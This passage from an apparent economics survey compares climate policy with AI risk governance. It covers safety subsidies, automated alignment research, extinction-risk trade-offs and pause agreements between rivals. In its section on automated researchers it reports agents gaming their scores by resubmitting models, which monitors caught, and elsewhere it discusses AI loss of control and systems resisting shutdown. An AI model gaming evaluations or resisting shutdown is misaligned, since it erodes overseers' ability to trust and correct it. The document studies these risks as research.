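In the first row, the government should put more scientists on the technology it knows to be harmful, which Gans calls "doubling down". Moving research to B would be a mistake, although it looks cautious.

This warning is useful for harms such as lost privacy, which may stay about the same as a product improves. It is much less convincing for a system that could help design weapons, because the harm probably grows with the system's ability. If A does 12 units of harm for every 10 units of benefit, a version that is twice as good does 24 units of harm for 20 units of benefit. Gans notes that the more complicated trade-off disappears when harm grows in proportion to benefit.

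He also ranks the policies a government could use once people know that A is harmful. A ban on research into A is the worst, because companies keep using the version they already have. A ban on using A is better, a tax equal to the harm is at least as good as that ban, and liability for harm is at least as good as the tax. Bans look better if the harm would outweigh the benefits of even an improved version, as it would for most catastrophes. The ranking barely applies to research whose harm could occur during testing, since in the model all harm comes from adoption.

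The economists' pro-worker proposals face a similar problem. Gans argues in *wtf is pro worker ai* that nobody can reliably predict which technologies will help workers. An AI tool that lets more people teach well could raise their pay but lower the pay of experienced teachers. He points out that universal education also made scarce skills common, and nobody calls it anti-worker. Acemoglu and colleagues admit some of this uncertainty, saying they cannot predict whether employers will use the cleaners' assistant for surveillance.

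A government can avoid some of these errors by funding tests and research into several approaches, then supporting fewer of them as evidence arrives. An earlier version of *Differential technology development* (2022) adds that steering may still be useful late in the spread of a harmful technology, which makes an early guess less urgent.

### Will safety research be cheaper later?

If AI systems can soon do safety research themselves, paying people to do it now may be as wasteful as buying solar panels just before their price collapses. Suppose a research programme costs $100 million today and AI could do it for $10 million in five years. At a 4% discount rate, waiting cuts the present value of its cost to about $8 million. Waiting would still be a mistake if a disaster that the research could have prevented happened in year three.

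*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), an August study carried out largely at Anthropic, provides evidence for such a fall in cost. The researchers built AI agents from the company's Claude Opus 4.8 model and told them to fix ten known problems in smaller models, including deception, flattery of users and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip and received a score. The agents shared results so they could improve on one another's methods.

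The researchers took several precautions against false success. The agents could not copy behaviour from a stronger model or see the test questions. Each score combined three to five tests and was zero if a method failed to improve on any one of them. A method also failed if it significantly lowered the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. This check does not reject methods that increase capability, so some of the methods that passed may also have increased it.

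For all ten problems, the top-scoring method also improved results on a test the agents had never been told about. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and usually reduced the bad behaviour in simulated conversations.

Anthropic's *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* compared the agents with 28 safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. After an average of 6.4 hours, the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems for which people proposed one. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, compared with 20% for the human researchers.

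The comparison favored the agents. People could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it was partly luck. The difference in cost is harder to dismiss. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, and a researcher costs $150. Five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, not counting the chips that train the small models, while one researcher working for eight hours costs $1,200.

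In a smaller trial, a Claude Sonnet 5 agent worked on an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8 that lacked most of its safety training. In about 60 hours, it raised the model's score on simulated conversations to 65%, close to the released version's 72%. Earlier in the year, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) described AI agents working on how to supervise models smarter than people. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, the agents outperformed human researchers at training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision.

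Chen and colleagues limit their claims to problems that a test can measure. Somebody has to notice a new kind of failure and build a test for it before the agents can work on it. They also did not check whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. The agents cheated in 2.4% of their attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model in the hope of a lucky score. The monitors caught these cases, but the agents were not trying very hard to hide them.

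Slow experiments may also be a problem. The agents could try about 150 methods in two days because each training run took half an hour. If a failure appeared only after a model had worked on a task for three days, five agents would need about 90 days to test that many. Capability research may get feedback sooner, in which case safety would fall behind even though both were improving.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) raises the more basic objection that automated safety research could look convincing and still contain serious errors that neither people nor AI systems notice, because many safety questions have no clear test. This could happen even if no system tried to sabotage the work. If each model helps make the next one safe, the chance of at least one such error grows with each generation. With an invented 5% chance of an undetected error per generation, the chance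 of at least one in five generations is about 23%.

Cheaper research later is therefore a good reason to postpone some safety work but not all of it. Fixes for known, measurable faults can wait longest, unless people are already using the faulty models. Work on finding new faults, building tests and checking automated research has to come first, because the cheaper later research depends on it.

### What to measure

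The amount of money spent on safety cannot show whether spending early is worthwhile. The more useful quantity is how far safety research depends on its own past results and how far it depends on the general ability of AI. A simple way to write this is

new safety results per researcher = k × S^φ × C^χ

Here S is accumulated safety knowledge, C is the capability of the AI available to researchers, and k is a constant. The exponents φ and χ show how strongly S and C, respectively, affect researchers' productivity. If φ is 0.8, doubling safety knowledge makes each researcher 74% more productive. If φ is 0.2, it adds only 15%. A high φ favours doing more safety research early, while a low φ and a high χ favour waiting for better AI.

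Chen and colleagues provide a first hint about φ. When they removed the agents' survey of earlier research, the share of the gap closed on flattery fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. When they stopped the agents from reading one another's results, it fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. Each change cut the score by more than a quarter, which suggests that past work matters. But each comparison rests on a single run, and the agents without the survey could still search the internet and use what their model had learned in training.

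A better experiment would give the same agents safety research from different years, and then give the same research to weaker and stronger agents. If old research with new agents did almost as well as new research with new agents, a government would lose little by waiting. The experiment would also need to include problems without ready-made tests, because later automation is least certain to help with those.

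A high φ would not be enough to make the subsidy temporary, because customers would also have to choose the safer system once it was good enough. Researchers could study whether they would by comparing sales as the difference in performance narrows. If the safer option is an extra step that protects other people, a company could still save money by leaving it out.

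## The cost of delay against the risk of catastrophe in AI

Whether a safety subsidy or a pause is worthwhile depends on how much risk of catastrophe society should accept for the benefits AI may bring. Stern and Nordhaus reached different answers on climate largely because emissions cuts cost money now and prevent damage centuries later, so the result depends heavily on the discount rate. If advanced AI arrives within a few decades, the same people would enjoy its benefits or die in a catastrophe. The discount rate would then apply to both outcomes, so it would matter less, and a higher rate could even favour caution.

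### How much risk is growth worth?

The economist Charles Jones studied the simplest form of this trade-off in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), a working paper that *American Economic Review: Insights* published in 2024. In his first model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by a rate g and has a probability δ of killing everyone. Society should keep using it until

v(c) = g/δ, where v(c) = u(c)/(u′(c)c)

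Here u(c) is a person's well-being at consumption c, and u′(c) is the value of an extra dollar. The ratio v(c) is therefore the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and takes yearly consumption to be about $40,000, so v is about 6. The discount rate drops out because discounting shrinks the loss from extinction and the gain from growth by the same proportion, since both extend over the whole future.

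Suppose AI raises growth to 10% a year and the yearly risk of extinction is 1%. The ratio of growth to risk, g/δ, is then 10, and society should continue until v has risen from 6 to 10. How long that takes depends on γ, which measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer (the η of the Ramsey rule). If γ is 1, consumption has to grow 55-fold, which takes 40 years and carries a 33% chance of extinction. If γ is 2, society should stop after 4.5 years, when people are 57% richer and the accumulated risk is 4%. If γ is 3, it should stop after 2.4 years, when the accumulated risk is 2%.

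If the yearly risk is 2% instead, g/δ is 5, which is already below 6, and society should not use the AI at all. Jones says that he made up both risk figures. They are too close for any existing evidence to distinguish, yet with γ at 1, moving from the lower figure to the higher one reduces the justified period of AI use from 40 years to zero. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports a similar dependence on γ. When γ exceeds 1, a planner tolerates very little extinction risk however much AI speeds up growth.

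### What longer lives change

In Jones's second model, AI poses a one-time risk of extinction at launch. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table shows the highest risk worth taking.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
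| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

With γ at 2, even infinite consumption is worth only a 7.1% risk, because the model limits well-being and Americans today already have six sevenths of the maximum. This limit does not apply to longer life. Halving the death rate raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and people are willing to risk some of the years they have to gain many more.

The discount rate matters again in this model, and its effect depends on whether AI lengthens lives. Jones lowers the rate for the case with infinite consumption and γ at 2. If AI doesn't lengthen lives, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because the future that extinction would destroy now counts for more. If AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%, because all later generations would live longer too. Part of that rise comes from population growth, since the death rate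 falls while the birth rate stays the same. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births, a planner who does not discount would still accept a 50% risk to double everyone's lifespan.

Jones's models leave out spending on safety, but a 2025 paper of his considers how much to spend on reducing AI's existential risk. At the earlier paper's value of $10 million per life, a programme that lowered the chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point would be worth $10,000 to each person. That is 2.5% of consumption every year for ten years, without counting anybody not yet born. However, it is hard to know whether a given programme lowers the risk at all.

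### When standing still is also dangerous

In Jones's first model, a society that stops using AI faces no further risk of extinction. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that this is wrong if a risky technology already exists. They distinguish risk that accumulates over time from risk that comes with progress. A nuclear arsenal is dangerous every year it exists, while switching on an untested kind of machine carries a one-time risk, whether it happens this year or in ten years.

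If a civilisation passes through a series of technology levels, its total hazard is

H = Σ (hᵢtᵢ + kᵢ)

where hᵢ is the yearly risk at level i, tᵢ is the number of years spent there, and kᵢ is the risk of the step to that level. The chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). Faster development shortens tᵢ but leaves kᵢ alone. The table uses invented figures for ten levels, with a risk of 0.1% a year and 0.5% per step.

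| Years at each level | Hazard from time | Hazard from progress | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 22% |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 14% |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 10% |

A civilisation that stopped at one of these levels forever would eventually be certain to suffer the catastrophe.

Growth can also lower risk because richer societies are willing to sacrifice more for safety, much as v rises with consumption in Jones's model. Risk may then rise at first and fall later, a pattern Trammell and Aschenbrenner call an existential risk Kuznets curve. Faster growth brings the safer period forward. They conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may be high. Below that rate, faster growth brings both more consumption and less risk.

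The argument is weaker if haste makes each step more dangerous. If doubling the speed also doubles the risk per step, cutting the time per level from ten years to five leaves the total hazard at 0.15, and cutting it to two and a half years raises the hazard to 0.225. The Kuznets curve is also open to question. *Summary: High risk, low reward*, a forum post on the philosopher David Thorstad's work, describes his objection to Aschenbrenner's 2020 version of the model, which assumed that consumption causes the risk. If new technology causes it instead, there is much less reason to expect growing wealth to reduce it.

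The result also concerns speeding up technology in general, which is a different policy from speeding up AI alone. McAleese (2022) considers AI alone in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* Delaying superintelligent AI gives researchers more time to make it safe, but prolongs exposure to other dangers that it could reduce, such as those from synthetic biology. Delay tends to lower total risk if the risk from AI is large compared with all the others, and to raise it if the risk from AI is small.

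### Bostrom's case for people now alive

Jones also leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer, though he says this may be the best choice. Houlden (2024) added pauses to his model in a forum post. After correcting an error in the code a year later, he found that pausing was best in some cases.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the fullest treatment of delay in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligent AI could prevent most of those deaths if it went well. He counts only the interests of people who already exist.

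His first calculation assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that they would have about 1,400 if AI let everybody keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching at once raises average life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below 97%.

That threshold alarms some people far less than others, because an average doesn't show who gains and who loses. A launch that was certain to kill 96% of people would pass the same test, since the survivors' 1,400 years would bring the average to 56. Jones notes that his models also treat a 10% chance of extinction like the certain death of 10% of the population, and that many people would see the two differently. Bostrom's later models account for differences between people and for extra years becoming less valuable as they add up. The old and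 the ill have the most to gain from an early launch, while the young and comfortable have more reason to wait.

By the same method, discounting at 3% a year lowers the threshold from 97% to about 44%, because most of the 1,400 years are too far away to count for much. So a high discount rate is a reason to postpone AI, just as it was a reason to postpone emissions cuts. Bostrom adds that this effect can reverse if life after AI would also be much better, since impatient people want the better life sooner.

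When society can choose the date, waiting makes AI safer but people keep dying in the meantime. Without discounting, the best delay in Bostrom's model is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

Here p₀ is the risk of launching today, r is the rate at which safety work lowers that risk, and m₀ (2.5%) and m₁ (0.07%) are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the bracketed term is below 1, the best launch date is today.

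The formula gives the middle column of the table, for a starting risk of 50%. The last column shows what happens if only humanity's survival matters. It uses a rule that Bostrom attributes to Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*. Under this rule, society should wait until the yearly proportional gain in the chance of a safe launch falls to the background risk of extinction. The background risk here is Stern's figure of 0.1% a year, and a successful launch ends it.

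| Yearly fall in the risk from AI | Best delay for people now alive | Best delay for humanity's survival |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 170 years |
| 10% | 9 years | 38 years |
| 50% | 4 years | 8 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 3 years |

For people now alive, waiting is pointless if safety improves very slowly, because most of them would die before the improvement made much difference. Future generations lose nothing by being born before the launch instead of after it, if humanity survives, so for them even slow progress is worth waiting for. If safety improves by 10% a year, the risk at launch is about 19% in the first column and just under 1% in the second.

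This is the main objection to drawing policy from Bostrom's paper, and he largely concedes it. He leaves the interests of future generations for later work, and notes that in 2003 he found that even very long delays could be best if those interests are counted. According to a note at the top of the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, anyone who wants the best date all things considered has to take other factors into account. Governments give much more weight to living people than to distant generations, so the calculation is relevant to them, but few would give later generations no weight. People now alive can also object on their own behalf. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, writes that he is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he reaches 65.

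Bostrom's practical advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety work to progress fastest just after researchers have a superintelligent system to study, and then to slow down. A pause of some months or a few years at that point would achieve more than the same pause today, especially if tests could show whether to extend it. The plan only works if somebody can still stop at the last moment. He also warns that a pause could backfire. An early pause that seems pointless could discredit a later one, a short pause could become permanent, and unused computing power could build up and cause a sudden jump in capability once the pause ends.

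### A limit on danger and a limit on delay

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks whether a regulator can promise both that the monthly risk of catastrophe will stay below a ceiling and that no advance will arrive more than a year late. The year represents the time a rival would need to catch up. The catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control over AI.

The scenario covers the period from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly all intellectual work. At full speed this takes 18 months and ends in catastrophe with a probability of 75%. The laboratory divides its computing power, which doubles every six months, between customers, research on capability and research on safety. The monthly hazard is

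λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

F is the capability of the best model. As in the earlier example, h is the danger of having such a model and k is the danger of advancing to a stronger one. S is accumulated safety knowledge, which lowers both h and k.

Whether the two promises are compatible depends on how fast S can grow:

1. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's hazard from mere operation would be 2.82 a month. The ceiling is 0.049, so safety research has to cut the hazard by a factor of 57, or almost six halvings.
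2. With all computing power on safety and research as productive as the scenario assumes, each halving takes 2.9 months. The whole reduction takes at least 17.2 months.
3. The deadline allows 30 months, 18 at full speed and 12 of delay. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed, even 30 months are too few, and no rule can keep both promises.

Gan also constructs a policy that works if productivity is at least 69% of the assumed level. For the first year, the laboratory stops improving its models and puts all its computing power into safety. After that year it has four times as much computing power, so it can repeat the original development path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and keep the rest on safety. The year of waiting adds little danger because the first model is still fairly safe. At full speed, three quarters of the risk comes in the last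 three months.

The policy leaves a 2% risk of catastrophe if safety research is as productive as assumed, and an 8% risk if it is only 69% as productive. The 2% figure is the fairer one to compare with the 75% risk at full speed. Customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, but they would notice the loss more than that figure suggests because they get nothing for the first 30 months. If the period at full speed lasted 36 months instead of 18, they would lose 43%.

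At the assumed productivity, a version that sacrifices less spends 7.5 months learning and gives up 4.1% of five-year services, but it leaves an 8% risk. Evidence that safety research works would therefore greatly reduce the sacrifice involved in promising a strict limit.

These numbers are based on judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group supplied the 75%, the 18 months and the estimate that strict regulation would lower the risk to 40%, from which Gan inferred the productivity of safety research. Nobody has measured that productivity. Other forecasts of the danger are much lower, and Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5% to 10%. If the risk starts at 10%, the same loss of services could reduce it by at most ten percentage points.

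The policy also depends on early safety knowledge remaining useful for later models. If half of that knowledge becomes obsolete, even the assumed productivity of safety research is too low. If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down can increase the risk. In that case, a permanent cap on research that stretches the 18 months to 30 would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because dangerous models would be in use for longer. Delay helps in this model only by giving researchers time to make AI safer, since the regulator never learns from it how dangerous AI is.

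### Does the dismal theorem apply to AI?

Under Weitzman's dismal theorem, a fat tail can make the expected loss unlimited, which might seem to make all these calculations unnecessary. AI researchers have even less data on the worst outcomes than climate scientists do, because they have no record of superintelligent AI.

But extinction is a single outcome, with no worse versions further along the tail. In Jones's models, its cost is the well-being that people would otherwise have had, which is finite when the discount rate is high enough. Uncertainty about the probability does not make the expected cost infinite. If the chance of extinction is equally likely to be 1%, 10% or 50%, society can treat it as about 20% for a choice it makes only once. The theorem fits better if AI might leave people alive but arbitrarily poor, because the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as people get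 poorer.

The loss from extinction can still become infinite if an analyst counts all future generations without discounting. In Jones's second model, the acceptable risk then falls to zero if AI does not lengthen lives. But when γ is 1 or less, the same model gives infinite consumption infinite value, so society should accept any risk short of certain extinction to get it. Jones finds this unappealing, which is one reason he prefers a γ above 1.

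A more ordinary difficulty is that extinction is possible whether society launches AI now or waits. Suppose, with invented figures, that launching now has a 5% chance of causing extinction but removes all other extinction risks. Waiting ten years lowers the risk from AI to 3%, but leaves a 0.1% chance each year that another technology causes extinction. The total risk is then 5% for launching now and about 4% for waiting. If extinction is an infinite loss, both choices have an infinite expected loss, and the theorem cannot be used to choose between them. If the loss is finite, however large, waiting is better because extinction is less likely.

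If the background risk of extinction is 0.3% a year instead, waiting has a total risk of 5.9% and launching now is better. The preferred option changes at about 0.2% a year, and nobody can estimate the background risk that precisely.

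## Where the comparison between climate and AI fails

Climate economists rely on five assumptions that are weaker for AI and may not hold. They assume that analysts can measure harm in a common unit, that a government will still be able to correct its mistakes, and that a clean technology can provide the same service as the dirty one. They also assume that a country that holds back does not give its rivals a decisive advantage, and that institutions have decades to learn and reach agreement. People who defend the comparison have a reply on each point.

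### Counting the harm

A tonne of carbon dioxide from a German power plant warms the planet as much as a tonne from Brazilian cars, so governments can charge the same price for both. LawAI, a research institute, notes that a tonne's contribution to climate risk is relatively transparent, even though nobody can easily trace a particular harm to a particular emission. It is far harder to see how much an AI company's actions add to AI risk, so a tax on that risk would be difficult to apply.

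AI risk is also not proportional to activity. In a forum comment, Lester points out that 1,000 motorists do about 1,000 times as much harm as one, whereas the first company to train a model at a new level of capability adds more risk than the companies that follow it. Suppose five companies use the same amount of computing power to train similar models, and the first adds expected harm worth €10 billion while the other four add €1 billion each. A tax on computing power that raised €14 billion, the total expected harm, would charge each company €2.8 billion. The first company, which took the riskiest step, would pay €7.2 billion too little, and each of the others would pay €1.8 billion too much.

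Defenders of the comparison would still use computing power as a proxy for harm. The World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) proposes auctioning permits and using the revenue to pay for audits and safety testing in countries that lack them. It also concedes that "Compute is not harm" and treats permits as only one layer of governance. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) considers taxes on the calculations a company runs, the electricity its data centres use, and the tokens (pieces of text) it sells. Such taxes would serve the paper's aim of encouraging efficiency, but an efficient model can be as dangerous as a wasteful one.

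Computing power probably works better as a threshold for regulation than as the basis for a tax. A tax has to be roughly proportional to the harm, while a threshold only has to catch most of the dangerous models. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations.

The carbon unit is partly a convention, because governments had to choose a period over which to compare gases. By the IPCC's figures, a tonne of methane is equivalent to about 28 tonnes of carbon dioxide over a century but about 80 over twenty years. The unit has not produced an agreed price either, and estimates of the social cost of carbon vary widely. But countries that disagree about the price can still check how many tonnes each of them emits, and AI risk has no equivalent measure for them to check.

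Some AI harms, such as lost skills and displaced workers, accumulate gradually, and analysts can measure each in its own way. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) recommends matching each tax to a specific harm and objective, which may include sharing the gains from AI or paying for regulators. This works well for lost income or a data centre's pollution, but it doesn't provide one price that covers both a lost job and a small chance of catastrophe.

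### Losing the ability to correct mistakes

In Pindyck's example, a government that waits and gets bad news adopts the policy in year ten. Climate change may have made that government poorer, but it can still pass laws and collect taxes. With AI, the bad news could be that people have lost control of a system, or that a small group has used one to seize power permanently. Either event would weaken the government's ability to respond when the need was greatest.

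Suppose, with invented numbers, that deploying a system brings a benefit of 10 and the system has a 10% chance of having a serious flaw. The flaw does harm of 20 if somebody can withdraw the system and 500 if nobody can.

| Chance that a flawed system cannot be withdrawn | Expected value of deployment |
|---|---|
| 0% | 8.0 |
| 10% | 3.2 |
| 20% | −1.6 |

Deployment stops being worthwhile at about 17%. A government could know exactly how likely the flaw was and still make the wrong decision if it misjudged this second probability.

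The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener, who co-wrote a comparison of AI and climate policy with Rowell, distinguishes the risk of a one-time catastrophe from ordinary problems of shared resources, like overfishing. According to CSER's *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, a summary of one of his lectures, societies can learn from experience to manage shared resources. They have no such chance with a one-time catastrophe. In *The tragedy of the uncommons*, Wiener (2016) argues that this inability to learn is a better reason for precaution than uncertainty is.

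Wiener also expects experts to worry more than the public about rare catastrophes. *Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by a climate campaigner, cites an Anthropic survey that fits this expectation about the public. Job loss was the most common concern, at 64%, and rogue AI was the least common, at 27%. Governments may neglect such risks even if voters do worry. An Australian Treasury (2026) lecture uses AI and bioterrorism as case studies to examine why governments and markets are likely to spend too little on reducing extinction risk. One reason is that much of the benefit goes to other countries and later generations.

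One reply is that climate change could also do damage that nobody can correct. *Is Climate Change Ungovernable?* reviews how warming could threaten civilisation within two or three centuries if the climate is very sensitive and crosses several tipping points. It also predicts that major emitters will reverse their climate policies, so a government that could correct a mistake may not do so. Ojanen (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of Long‐Term Governance Problems*, finds that both climate tipping points and misaligned advanced AI could have irreversible effects, and calls for precaution against both.

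This narrows the difference but doesn't remove it. A parliament can still limit further emissions after an ice sheet has melted, whereas an AI system that resists shutdown stops people from limiting what it does next. The two cases become truly alike only if warming destroys civilisation.

The other reply is that the probability of losing control is disputed. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* argues that policymakers should spend most of their time on more urgent AI risks, although they will eventually need safeguards as systems approach human intelligence. If the chance of losing the ability to correct a mistake is far below the 17% in the example above, the usual reasoning about waiting and correcting still applies. The essay in *Resources* draws the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty. Like Weitzman on climate, it holds that even an unlikely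 catastrophe can justify strong policy. Wiener also supports precaution, but warns that careless precautions can create other catastrophic risks.

### A substitute without the danger

A household's lights work equally well on coal or solar power. Solar power is now cheaper than coal, according to Second Thoughts' *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, so in many places the cleaner choice no longer requires a sacrifice. Substitutes also helped the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out ozone-damaging gases. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) credits its success to alternative technologies, a clear scientific consensus, and economic terms that made joining attractive to developing countries.

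In AI, the useful capability and the dangerous one are often the same, as Acemoglu and Lensman assumed. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) observes that models that help design drugs may also help people make new pathogens or automate cyberattacks. An agent that can work alone for a week is useful to an accountant partly because nobody has to supervise it, but the lack of supervision also makes it risky.

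*Notes from the other existential risk* adds that nobody claimed fossil fuels would cure cancer, so restraint is harder to defend for AI than it was for coal. But fossil fuels also brought enormous benefits, including heating, transport and cheap fertiliser. The more important difference is that clean energy can now provide most of those benefits, while no safer technology yet does everything the most capable AI systems do.

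The best reply is that narrow systems could still replace general ones for some jobs. Suppose a company gains €100 million a year from a general model and €80 million from a set of narrow tools. The company would switch only if a charge on general models exceeded €20 million a year. If the narrow tools improved enough to be worth €98 million, a charge of just over €2 million would be enough.

In 1979, solar power was far too expensive to compete with coal, and policy later helped to close the price gap. So the lack of a good substitute for general AI today doesn't show that there will never be one. But solar panels could improve without making coal plants better. Developers often build narrow AI tools from general models, so these safer tools may keep depending on the riskier models.

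A company can also limit a general model, for instance by leaving detailed virology out of its training data. This could work for dangers that require specific knowledge. It is less promising for dangers that come from a general ability such as long-term planning, because many valuable tasks need the same ability.

### Rivals who gain by racing

A country that cuts its emissions bears the cost while everybody shares the benefit, so each country is tempted to leave the cuts to others. The country that cuts may also lose some factories to countries with weaker rules, but rivals that keep burning coal do not gain the power to dominate it.

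The blog post *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) ranks the outcomes for one country from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or surpasses people at most mental work.

| | Climate in the long run | AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries hold back | 4 | 3 |
| Only the other country holds back | 3 | 4 |
| Neither holds back | 2 | 2 |
| Only this country holds back | 1 | 1 |

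In the AGI column, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. According to the post, climate has the same ranking of options in the short run, but this will probably change as the damage grows and countries deal with one another repeatedly. The post describes a similar change as doubtful for AGI, because the first country to build AGI may lock in its lead and rivals cannot easily see how far ahead it is.

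The post also raises the strongest objection to its own table, that a country wins the race only if it can control what it builds. Suppose victory is worth 10, mutual restraint is worth 4, and losing control is worth −50. A country that expects its rival to hold back should hold back too if racing carries more than a 10% chance of losing control. But governments act on what they believe, so evidence of danger helps only if both sides accept it. *Who's Driving?* (2025) proposes another route to cooperation. In its model, shared investments in safety become more valuable as more developers take part, and well-designed rules can make each developer better off cooperating than defecting.

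Even willing partners may be unable to keep an agreement for long. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival powers that pause work on more capable AI but continue safety research. The follower is six months behind the leader. If only the leader stopped, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, because at first 81% of its progress comes from learning from the leader's advances, and that learning slows as the gap closes.

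During the pause the gap stays the same, but each country's computing power doubles every six months. A secret programme that starts later therefore catches up faster, leaving the other side less time to find out and respond. To make cheating unattractive, the countries need monitoring of at least

m = ξ/w, with ξ = ln[(T − R)/(C − R)]

m is the monthly rate at which monitoring would discover a secret programme, and w is the time available to respond. C is the value of cooperating, T the value of cheating when the other side doesn't respond, and R the value of an open race. Gan sets C at 2.5, T at 3.2 and R at 1, so ξ is about 0.38. Monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27 times m, and neither country will accept a reduction larger than its gain from cooperating instead of racing.

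| Months into the pause | Time to catch up secretly (months) | Cost of enough monitoring | Gain from cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.5 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.5 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 1.5 |

From month 18.9, the cost exceeds the gain, and at least one country would refuse to pay. That date depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is possible |
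|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Restarting research takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The follower has equal computing power and learns nothing from the leader | Never |

Matched safety research helps by making cooperation safer and therefore more valuable. With cheaper monitoring, the limit is 31.8 months because the pause is planned to end at 36 months. A secret programme that started later than the limit could not catch up before both sides restarted.

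A plan from the AI Futures Project would have the United States and China pause for five years, from 2035 to 2040, more than three times as long as the agreement in Gan's main example. Limiting the production of new chips as well as their use should help, because the growth in computing power, which Gan treats as given, shortens the response time.

The dates are much less reliable than the mechanism. Gan chose the game's values without evidence. Even at the start, a secret programme has a 68% chance of escaping discovery until it is too late, because the monitoring only has to make cheating not worth the risk. The example also assumes that overtaking a paused leader is decisive in itself, although in the same model a leader that restarts on schedule still reaches the final level of capability first. When Gan replaces the game's risks with the much higher ones from the underlying scenario,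 an agreement is possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before then, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather stay paused than respond to cheating.

In the model, restraint by one country can also make everybody less safe, whereas when one country cuts emissions, extra pollution elsewhere usually offsets only part of the cut. A monthly ceiling on risk lowers the chance that the leader causes a catastrophe from 75% to 65% if there is no follower. But if a follower is racing, the same ceiling raises the global chance from 80% to 97%, because it slows the leader when AI is most dangerous and lets a less careful rival catch up. A mutual 12-month pause lowers the global chance to 27%. The global figures assume that the first country to finish also ends the danger from the other.

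The most hopeful reply is that fewer parties have to agree on AI than on climate. *Notes from the other existential risk* contrasts billions of emitters with a handful of leading AI laboratories and a dozen or two important states, at least for now. Gan adds that cooperation is easier when a few players share a large stake, and that the United States and the Soviet Union limited their strategic weapons. But AI training is harder to verify than nuclear testing because it happens inside data centres, whereas nuclear tests produce seismic waves that other countries can detect.

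The same climate essay warns against writing China off. Many campaigners once thought China was wrecking climate talks, but it now makes more than 80% of the world's solar panels. That is a good reason to be cautious about predicting what a country will do, but it is less encouraging about rivalry. Cheap Chinese panels help other countries cut their emissions, whereas the American government fears a Chinese lead in AI.

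### Decades or years

Climate institutions grew slowly. The first World Climate Conference met in 1979, the Kyoto Protocol followed in 1997 and the Paris Agreement in 2015. The first global summit on AI safety met in Britain in 2023. At the same pace, AI would have an equivalent of the Kyoto Protocol in 2041 and of the Paris Agreement in 2059.

That may be far too late. The *Resources* essay notes that the greatest climate risks lie decades or even centuries ahead, while some AI experts warn of a catastrophe within several years. *Will AGI arrive before the worst climate tipping points* uses a forecast from the prediction site Metaculus that gives a median date of 2033 for AGI and a one in four chance that it arrives by 2028. Many experts expect AGI much later, but a government cannot count on that.

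AI policy also has less to build on than climate policy. The Ethics Centre contrasts the IPCC and the hundreds of billions of dollars spent on cutting emissions with a handful of underfunded AI safety institutes. Climate scientists can measure greenhouse gases and temperature, even if economists disagree about the damage from warming. AI researchers have no accepted way to measure how dangerous a model is, and private companies hold much of the information they would need.

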